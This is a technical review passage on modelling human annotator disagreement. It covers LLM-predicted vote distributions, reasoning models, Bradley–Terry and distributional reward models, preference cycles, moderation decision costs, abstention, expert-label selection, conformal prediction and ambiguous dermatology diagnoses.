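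Correcting the answers with isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the chatbots, but they remained far behind RoBERTa. The target of such a correction matters as much here as it did for classifiers. In *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2024), the BEiT3 model answered questions about images, and its total variation distance from people's answers was 0.44. Temperature scaling raised the distance to 0.49 when aimed at accuracy and lowered it to 0.34 when aimed at people's answers.

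The four chatbots are small or inexpensive models, but larger ones also vary too little. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They included Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and models rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as crops perishing after a drought. Each of the 210 items received ratings from 25 to 30 people and 30 ratings from each model. People's ratings were more spread out than Gemini 3's on every item, and the other models almost never matched people's spread.

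Raising the temperature made some models produce endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's. Telling the models to answer as different people had little effect. Pooling all eight models' ratings helped, but the pooled ratings were still further from the original human ratings than a second group of people's ratings were. Kamath and colleagues asked for the models' own ratings, so their results don't show how well the models could have predicted the spread of people's ratings if asked to.

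Disagreement between models can still help identify the items that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that human coders also disagreed about. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' agreement with a held-out human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. However, 13 models should not be treated as a panel of 13 people, because Kohli found that nine models shared so many errors that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

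A larger model isn't always better at reproducing human disagreement. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested six video-processing models from early 2025 on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. People often disagreed about whether a post was intolerant, amusing or thought-provoking. Each model answered five times per post, and the table compares its share of "yes" answers with people's, using the Brier score (lower is better).

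| Model and parameters | Intolerant | Amusing | Thought-provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models often do worse than medium-sized ones when people disagree. Their results clearly support this for intolerance, but the largest Qwen model was the best in its family on the other two questions. The scores are also noisy, because drawing only five answers per post adds an average of up to 0.05 to even a perfect model's score.

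### Predicting one annotator at a time

A model can predict each annotator's label and then pool the predictions, instead of predicting the whole distribution directly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition (LeWiDi), in which fifteen teams predicted judgements of irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and entailment. The three best systems overall all predicted individual annotators' labels first.

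For the winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 2025 model with 12 billion parameters, on each dataset. To predict an annotator's label, they gave the model about 16 to 35 of that person's earlier labels, followed by the new item. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also relied on examples of each annotator's labels. The next table shows how the winner's predicted distributions got better or worse when Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system. The scales differ, so the distances are comparable only within a column.

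| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Without demographics | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| Only one earlier label per annotator | 0.45 | 0.85 | 2.27 | 0.48 |
| Without fine-tuning on the dataset | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Always the most common distribution | 0.52 | 1.17 | 3.23 | 0.60 |

Examples of a person's past labels helped far more than their demographics, which agrees with what Orlikowski and colleagues found. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition can't show how well these systems would predict a new panel. Individual labels were hard to predict even for familiar annotators. On irony, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label.

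The scoring may also have favoured overconfident distributions. On sarcasm and entailment, Sorensen and Choi averaged the model's probabilities with its single best guesses because this scored better on the development data. Averaging may have helped because the probabilities were too cautious. However, the competition's distance measures depend on absolute differences, as total variation distance does, and with about five votes per item, predictions that ignore small minorities score better on such measures.

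### Does reasoning help?

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek's R1 models, released in January 2025, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with checkable answers, such as those in maths and programming, and trained the smaller versions to imitate R1's output. The models compared had from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the datasets covered hate speech, emotions and helpfulness.

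Stated percentages were closer to the vote shares than repeated sampling in more than 90% of comparisons, so the researchers used them to study reasoning. On items with a large minority, the R1 models beat the ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer to the vote shares in 62% of comparisons but were no better at telling disputed items from clear ones. Prompting ordinary chat models to reason step by step brought them closer to the vote shares in about 70% of comparisons.

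On the disputed items, however, a program that always answered "50%" would do better than the language models. Between a third and a half of the annotators held the minority view on each item, so the program would never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points. The language models' average errors were between 19 and 29 points because their predictions favored one side too strongly, and the R1 models' predictions were usually more one-sided than those of the ordinary models. In the examples of output that Ni and colleagues read, the R1 models tended to assume that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models considered people's different backgrounds.

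Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using seven open reasoning models, mostly from 2025. They measured token probabilities on three parts of ChaosNLI before and after each model reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human votes in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and data, including some where accuracy fell.

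They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. The reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the model that received it explained 68% to 83% of the variation in distance from the human votes. Reasoning therefore determined which answer got the most probability, but had much less influence on how the model divided the rest.

These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared the same models before and after reasoning, and a model trained to reason first may do badly when it has to answer at once. Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. Writing out reasoning may help, while training on problems with a single right answer may do harm. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help. Ni and colleagues forced the R1 models to continue reasoning and rarely saw a significant improvement.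 When Kamath and colleagues raised the reasoning effort on 30 items, the models' median ratings didn't change significantly.

### What a reward model learns from a split vote

A reward model gives each possible reply to a request a numerical score. Developers usually train it on pairs of replies for which annotators have chosen the better one, and then train a chatbot to write replies that score highly. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

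$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of annotators prefer A, the difference that fits is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

A 60% preference for A could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A and would choose it six times out of ten, or that 60% of people would always choose A and 40% would always choose B. In the first case it hardly matters which reply a user gets, but in the second, a chatbot that always gives A gives 40% of its users the reply they consistently like less. We could tell the cases apart by asking the same people twice. They would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first case (0.6² + 0.4²) and always in the second.

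Many preference datasets contain a good deal of disagreement but record only one winner per pair. With individual votes, the two replies' scores would differ by 0.405 if annotators split 60 to 40, and by 2.94, about seven times as much, if they split 95 to 5. When only the winner is recorded, training loses this distinction, because the loss for either pair keeps falling as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that give each reply a single score do treat disputed and undisputed pairs alike. Xu and colleagues warn that chatbots trained this way receive as much reward for a decisive choice on a disputed question as on one where people agree.

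### Preferences that form a cycle

Individual votes are not always enough, because some patterns of preference don't fit on any single scale. Suppose that annotators belong to three equally large groups, which rank three replies as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. In each pair, the winner gets two thirds of the votes. To match this, each winner's score would have to exceed the loser's by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But A would then have to be above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible because the three differences always add up to zero:

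$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each reply's total number of wins. Each of the three replies here wins two thirds of the votes in one pair and one third in the other, or half overall. They therefore all get the same score, and the model predicts one half for every pair, however many votes are collected, although the true split is always two thirds to one third.

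A standard calibration test could miss this failure. If we show the replies in random order, people prefer the first reply half the time, just as the model predicts. The model would have an ECE of zero but still be wrong by 17 percentage points on every pair. A model that knew the annotator's group could predict all the choices.

### Distributional reward models

Distributional reward models replace the single score with a range of possible scores. In one version that Zhang and colleagues tested, each reply gets a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which describe how annotators' ratings of it would vary. If ratings follow a normal distribution and vary independently for the two replies, the probability that someone prefers A is

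$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means that differ by 0.1, with a combined spread of 0.4 in the denominator, give 60%. So do means that differ by 0.5 with a combined spread of 2. In the first case, most people rate the replies almost equally, while in the second, many people strongly prefer one or the other.

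Votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because multiplying all the means and spreads by five leaves the predicted share unchanged. Developers also need to know how strongly people prefer a reply, for example from ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues had such information for both datasets. They tested whether the models could identify the pairs on which annotators had disagreed, and all the distributional models did this well. A version that predicted the probability of each of the five ratings did better than the one with means and variances.

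The mean-and-variance version still can't reproduce the cycle. Under the formula, more than half of people prefer A to B only if A has the higher mean, and A's mean can't be higher than B's if B's is higher than C's and C's is higher than A's. Xu and colleagues also mention mixture reward models, which combine several scoring functions. With one function for each of the three groups, such a model could represent the cycle exactly.

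### Should a model mirror the spread of opinion?

Some uses require a model to reproduce how opinions vary. Social scientists use language models to try out surveys before paying for real respondents, and a simulated population that nearly always gives the majority answer would mislead them. Chatbots that many people consult may also need to reflect this variation. If 60% of people hold one view on a contested question and a chatbot expresses that view in every conversation, the other 40% never see their own view in its answers. Xu and colleagues therefore propose measuring how closely a model's answers follow the distribution of human answers in the same context.

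But a match with public opinion doesn't make the answers good. If a fifth of the population believes something false about vaccines, a model that mirrors the population will repeat it to a fifth of its users. Even when no answer is wrong, mirroring can serve people badly. Suppose that 60% of users firmly want reply A and 40% firmly want reply B. A chatbot that always gives A satisfies 60% of them, while one that gives A 60% of the time satisfies only

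$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

Mirroring spreads the benefit more evenly, since people who want B get it 40% of the time instead of never. If the chatbot asked users which kind of reply they wanted, it could satisfy everyone.

Much of this conflict disappears if the model states the distribution of human answers instead of varying its own answers to match it. Jang and colleagues treat the gap between what GPT-4o can describe and how it answers as a failure. That is true for simulated surveys, but the gap can be an advantage for a chatbot that gives medical advice. The model can tell a user what share of people believe the false claim about vaccines and still give every user the correct answer.

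## How should a disputed case be decided?

Even if a model predicts people's judgements perfectly, a website still has to decide whether to remove a comment or leave it up. The website could use the model's probability to decide, but Baan and colleagues point out that an output of 50% for "toxic" may mean either that people are evenly split or that the model doesn't know.

A classifier with two labels outputs a single number, which can't show both how divided people are and how uncertain the model's estimate of that division is. Standard training fits one function from comments to probabilities and keeps no record of other functions that would have fitted the data almost as well.

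### Three ways to predict 50%

A model can express both by predicting a distribution over distributions, which assigns a probability to each possible share of "toxic" votes. The three models in this table all give the next vote a 50% chance of being "toxic".

| Model's belief about the share who would say "toxic" | Chance that ten votes are all the same | Prediction after one "toxic" vote | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
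|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 18% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first model is sure that people are split, so one more vote teaches it nothing. The second has no idea what people think. The third is sure that people agree, but not on which answer. The last two columns divide the entropy of the 50% prediction, which is 0.69 for all three:

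$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{expected disagreement}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Here $p$ is a possible judgement distribution and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a model's mixtures are calibrated, its expected disagreement equals people's real disagreement, averaged over all items with the same prediction. Expected disagreement can still be misleading for a single comment. Most of the uninformed model's entropy (0.50 of 0.69) counts as disagreement, because people would disagree a good deal under most of the shares to which it assigns probability.

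Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two annotators' independent answers about the same item, and let it see one answer before it predicts the other. They compare this to an exam in which a student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper. After training, the model needs no real annotator. It can treat its own guess $y$ as if an annotator had given it, and see how much its prediction changes:

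$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\big]$$

For the three models in the table, this gives 0, 0.083 and 0.25. If the model is calibrated on pairs of answers, $V$ is the average squared distance between its probability and the true share. On CIFAR-10H, these estimates were more accurate than those of several existing methods. A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance, but this can fail when they all miss the same pattern and give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

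### What would reduce the uncertainty?

Researchers usually define aleatoric uncertainty as the part that more data can't reduce and epistemic uncertainty as the part that it can. Baan and colleagues therefore treat variation among people as aleatoric and doubt about the model's prediction as epistemic.

The division is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that collecting more data of the same kind can't remove some ignorance, although one observation from another source could. For example, if all our annotators come from one group, hiring more from that group won't tell us how another group would judge the comment. Conversely, some disagreement that looks irreducible disappears when people get better information, such as a sharper photograph.

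*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty can be called reducible only relative to a stated resource. For a disputed comment, that resource might be more votes, the rest of the conversation, annotators from another group or a clearer rule. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a measure based on the decision being made and the loss from getting it wrong.

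### When the meaning of "toxic" changes the decision

Suppose a website considers wrongly removing a comment three times as bad as wrongly keeping one. If the probability of "toxic" is $p$, removing the comment has an expected cost of $3(1-p)$ and keeping it has an expected cost of $p$. Removal is better when

$$3(1-p) < p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.75$$

Six of ten annotators call our comment toxic. The table shows what the website should do under three of the meanings of "correct" discussed earlier. For the hidden-fact figure, we again assume that annotators are right 70% of the time and that toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common.

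| What the probability is about | 6 of 10 votes | Decision | 60 of 100 votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comment really is toxic | 0.845 | Remove | Almost 1 | Remove |
| Most people would say "toxic" | 0.73 | Keep | 0.98 | Remove |
| The next reader would say "toxic" | About 0.6 | Keep | About 0.6 | Keep |

The website and its critics can therefore agree about the votes and about how bad each error is, yet reach different decisions because one side estimates the probability of the hidden fact and the other estimates the probability of the next reader's response. The two probabilities lead to different actions only when wrongful removal is between about 1.5 and 5.4 times as bad as wrongful retention.

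The meaning of the penalties also depends on whether there is a hidden fact. If there is, the website makes at most one mistake. If only readers' responses count, removing the comment adds a penalty of 3 for each reader who would have found it acceptable, and keeping it adds a penalty of 1 for each reader who finds it toxic. The average penalty per reader is then 1.2 for removing the comment and 0.6 for keeping it.

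Another annotator can be worth paying for if there is a hidden fact. If the eleventh vote is "not toxic", the probability falls from 0.845 to 0.70, and the website should keep the comment instead of removing it. There is a 36% chance of such a vote, and changing the decision would then reduce the expected loss by 0.2, where wrongly keeping a comment is a loss of 1. The eleventh vote is therefore worth about 0.07. With enough independent votes, the website could be practically certain of the answer.

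If only readers' responses count, more votes can correct a poor estimate of the share but can't remove the disagreement. If all shares are equally likely beforehand, six votes out of ten leave an 11% chance that the true share is above 0.75. Asking more people may be worthwhile, since their votes could rule that out. But once the website knows that the share is 0.6, the expected loss from keeping the comment is 0.6 per reader, no matter how many more people it asks.

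### Leaving the decision to someone else

A website can also let its model abstain and send the comment to a human moderator. If the moderator is always right and costs 0.3 per comment, referral is the cheapest option when the probability is between 0.3 and 0.9, so our comment would be referred at either 0.6 or 0.845. But this calculation assumes that there is a right answer. If people have different standards, the moderator only adds another opinion, unless the website has given the moderator a rule to apply or the authority to decide.

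*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of abstention based on annotator disagreement. The main model, a large RoBERTa, learned from majority labels, and a separate, smaller model estimated how a crowd would vote on each item. The main model abstained when its predicted distribution was far from the estimated crowd vote. Most versions also added the entropy of the main model's prediction to this distance. Otherwise the model would answer when it and the crowd were both evenly split, which is when there is least reason to choose either label.

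For entailment, they trained the crowd model on part of ChaosNLI and tested the method on 312 of its other items. The usual approach, which abstains when the main model's confidence is low, could answer 8% of the items while getting 90% of its answers right. At that accuracy, a version of the new method that used total variation distance and entropy could answer 36%. Some of this gain may come from the extra data, because the crowd model was trained on items with 100 votes each and the main model was not.

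No hate-speech dataset had that many votes per post, so Khurana and colleagues trained small models to predict the labels of individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. On posts from the datasets used to train the main model, the method worked about as well as abstaining when confidence was low. It did better on three other datasets, but the researchers reported results for whichever set of annotators worked best on each one, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

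They also counted an answer as right if it matched the majority label. Abstaining on disputed items raises this kind of accuracy partly because small panels often produce unstable majorities. On a website, if the model abstains because it disagrees with a fairly united crowd, any careful annotator can probably correct it, but if it abstains because the crowd is split, someone has to decide whose view or which rule applies.

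### Choosing cases for expert review

When experts' time is limited, developers often send them the items a model is most uncertain about. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues that this wastes votes on items where people disagree and the model already predicts the disagreement. Lail's method treats a language model's prediction of how annotators would vote as a number of imaginary votes, then adds the real votes. The number of imaginary votes, called the trust, depends on how reliable such predictions have been for similar items.

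Suppose the model predicts an even split for two comments, and its prediction is worth five votes. One comment has no real votes yet, while the other has ten, split five to five. Both predictions are 50%, so their entropy is the same. But with $m_k$ as the predicted share of label $k$ and $n$ as the total number of real and imaginary votes, one more vote reduces the expected squared error by

$$\frac{1 - \sum_k m_k^2}{(n+1)^2}$$

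This is 0.5/36 = 0.014 for the comment with no votes and 0.5/256 = 0.002 for the comment with ten, so the next vote is about seven times as useful on the first.

To check the method against known answers, Lail had GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 language model, predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions of varying detail. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the model's real error and only 0.08 with how unpredictable the die was. The model's stated confidence was no help, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when it was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions.

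The second test used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, each with zero to ten votes already known. It used crowd workers' votes in place of expert labels. Each rule chose a tenth of the items to receive more votes, and Lail measured how much this reduced the total error of the predicted distributions.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing votes | 14.3 |
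| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the model's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by entropy was no better than choosing them at random. Picking the items with the fewest votes worked about as well as the new method, because the language model was about equally reliable on all the items. Lail had planned to base the main comparison on the value of one more vote, but the advantage of that version over entropy was inconclusive. The result is good evidence against collecting extra votes on the most uncertain predictions, but not yet a reason to prefer the full method to counting votes.

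### Prediction sets

Sometimes a model doesn't have to choose one answer. A doctor may want a list of diagnoses to consider, and conformal prediction is a method for making such lists with a guaranteed success rate. To include the correct label at least 80% of the time, developers do the following:

1. For each item in a calibration set, they record the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
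2. They choose a threshold that about 80% of the recorded probabilities reach. With 99 items, it is the 20th smallest.
3. For a new item, they list every label whose probability reaches the threshold.

The guarantee holds for any classifier if the new item comes from the same source as the calibration items. A poor classifier just produces longer lists. But the method needs correct labels, and *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when it is given majority labels.

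Suppose that for every photograph, 60% of dermatologists would diagnose a harmless mole and 40% a melanoma, and that a classifier predicts exactly these probabilities. The majority label is always "mole", so every recorded probability is 0.6, and the threshold is also 0.6. Every list contains only "mole", because the probability of "melanoma" is below the threshold. The list always includes the majority label, but it includes a randomly chosen dermatologist's diagnosis only 60% of the time.

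Stutz and colleagues' solution is Monte Carlo conformal prediction. It first turns the experts' answers for each calibration item into a distribution. In their dermatology data, each doctor ranked several possible diagnoses. A doctor's first choice counts as 1, the second as one half, the third as one third and so on, and the method scales the totals to sum to 1. It then draws several labels per item from this distribution and calculates the threshold from all of them. In our example, about 40% of the draws are "melanoma", each with a recorded probability of 0.4. The threshold for 80% coverage therefore falls to 0.4, so the list includes both diagnoses.

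They tested this on photographs of 1,949 cases covering 419 skin conditions. Lists calibrated on majority labels for 72% coverage (the paper also gives 73%) fell about 10 percentage points short of that target in how much of the experts' distribution they included. Monte Carlo conformal prediction reached the target, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. In one example, the shorter list left out melanoma, although dermatologists had included it in their rankings.

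The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. If the permitted error rate is $\alpha$, drawing one label per item guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$, but the result depends heavily on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per item makes the result more stable, but the repeated copies of each item break an assumption of the proof, and the guarantee drops to $1-2\alpha$. For a coverage target of 73%, the guarantee is only 46%. Stutz and colleagues can recover nearly the full guarantee by setting aside some calibration data for a correction.

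Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, prove the full $1-\alpha$ guarantee without that extra step. They use the ratio of how badly a label fits the new item to how badly the known labels fit the calibration items. This ratio is an e-value, meaning it is never negative and averages at most 1, so it is 5 or more at most 20% of the time. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so drawing several labels per item doesn't weaken the guarantee.

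The stronger guarantee came with longer lists in a test on 857 disputed images from CIFAR-10H. With a target of 70%, the lists based on e-values covered about 90% of the labels, while those from Stutz and colleagues' older method covered about 70%. A developer could also get a guaranteed 70% from the older method by aiming for 85%. Gauthier and colleagues say it is still an open problem why that method covers so much more in practice than it guarantees.

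All of these guarantees are averages over items, so a method can meet its target by covering every opinion on clear cases and leaving out many on disputed ones. The lists are also more useful to doctors than to moderators, because moderators have only two labels and a list of both "toxic" and "not toxic" is the same as abstaining. Ahdritz and colleagues describe another kind of prediction set, which contains whole judgement distributions. For our comment, the set might contain distributions in which between 52% and 68% of people would call it toxic. A website that removes comments only above 75% could then keep this one without knowing the exact share.

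### Disputed diagnoses

A test can settle some disputed medical cases but not others. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for skin-lesion images that five neural networks all misclassified. They found 823, whereas independent errors would have produced about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly.

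The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the dataset's labels 66.2% of the time on the images that the networks got right, but only 29.6% of the time on the difficult ones. They also agreed less with one another on the difficult images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 instead of 0.46. These images included 58 melanomas with a majority diagnosis, which was melanoma for 31 of them and a harmless mole for 18.

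Wrong labels probably don't explain these results. The researchers could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and biopsies had confirmed 245 of those. Cino and colleagues describe the cases as intrinsically ambiguous, which is true of the images but not of the lesions. Each lesion had a correct diagnosis even when the dermatologists disagreed, and most of them often missed it. A model that predicted their votes perfectly would have repeated their mistakes. The photographs were part of the problem, since the dermatologists found 18 of the 270 too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose properly. A better photograph or an examination in person might have helped more than a seventh dermatologist's opinion.

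When an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missed diagnosis, doctors don't need to settle the dispute before acting. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1/21, or about 5%. If four of ten dermatologists suspect melanoma, the lesion needs a biopsy whether we treat their votes as opinions or as evidence about a fact.

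A later outcome can also show who was right, but it may come too late to inform the decision, and treatment can prevent it. If a surgeon removes a lesion, nobody learns whether it would have spread. Doctors also tend to biopsy the lesions that worry them, so a model calibrated only on biopsy results may overstate the risk for patients whose lesions look harmless.

For some disputes there is no such test. Gitau describes a bone marrow cell to which a model gives a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being an immature B-cell. If the software reports only the likelier answer, the doctor can't see how close the decision was. In the earlier example, a count of 500 cells included 47 clear plasma cells and 6 disputed ones, and a diagnosis of multiple myeloma required at least 10%. If the model gives each of the six a 52% chance, naming the likelier type every time produces a result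 of 10.6%. Adding up the probabilities produces

$$\frac{47 + 6 \times 0.52}{500} \approx 10.0\%$$

which is almost exactly on the line. It would be more honest to tell the doctor that the result is between 9.4% and 10.6%, depending on six cells, and to mark those cells for review. If protein tests can't settle what the cells are, a more confident model would only hide the fact that the patient is on the borderline of the criterion.

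For the skin lesion, a clinician needs to know how specialists would judge the photograph and how often similar lesions turn out to be cancer. A useful report might state that about 40% of dermatologists would suspect melanoma, that biopsies found melanoma in 15% of similar lesions, and that the photograph is blurred. A single confidence score would hide why the case is uncertain and what might resolve it.

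Gitau also warns that doctors under time pressure may accept a model's answer without checking it. Gitau recommends making it easy for doctors to disagree and requiring them to confirm each recommendation before it enters the medical record. In 2024, there was little evidence on how much improving the model's probabilities would help with this problem. Baan and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how models with different calibration scores affect their users.
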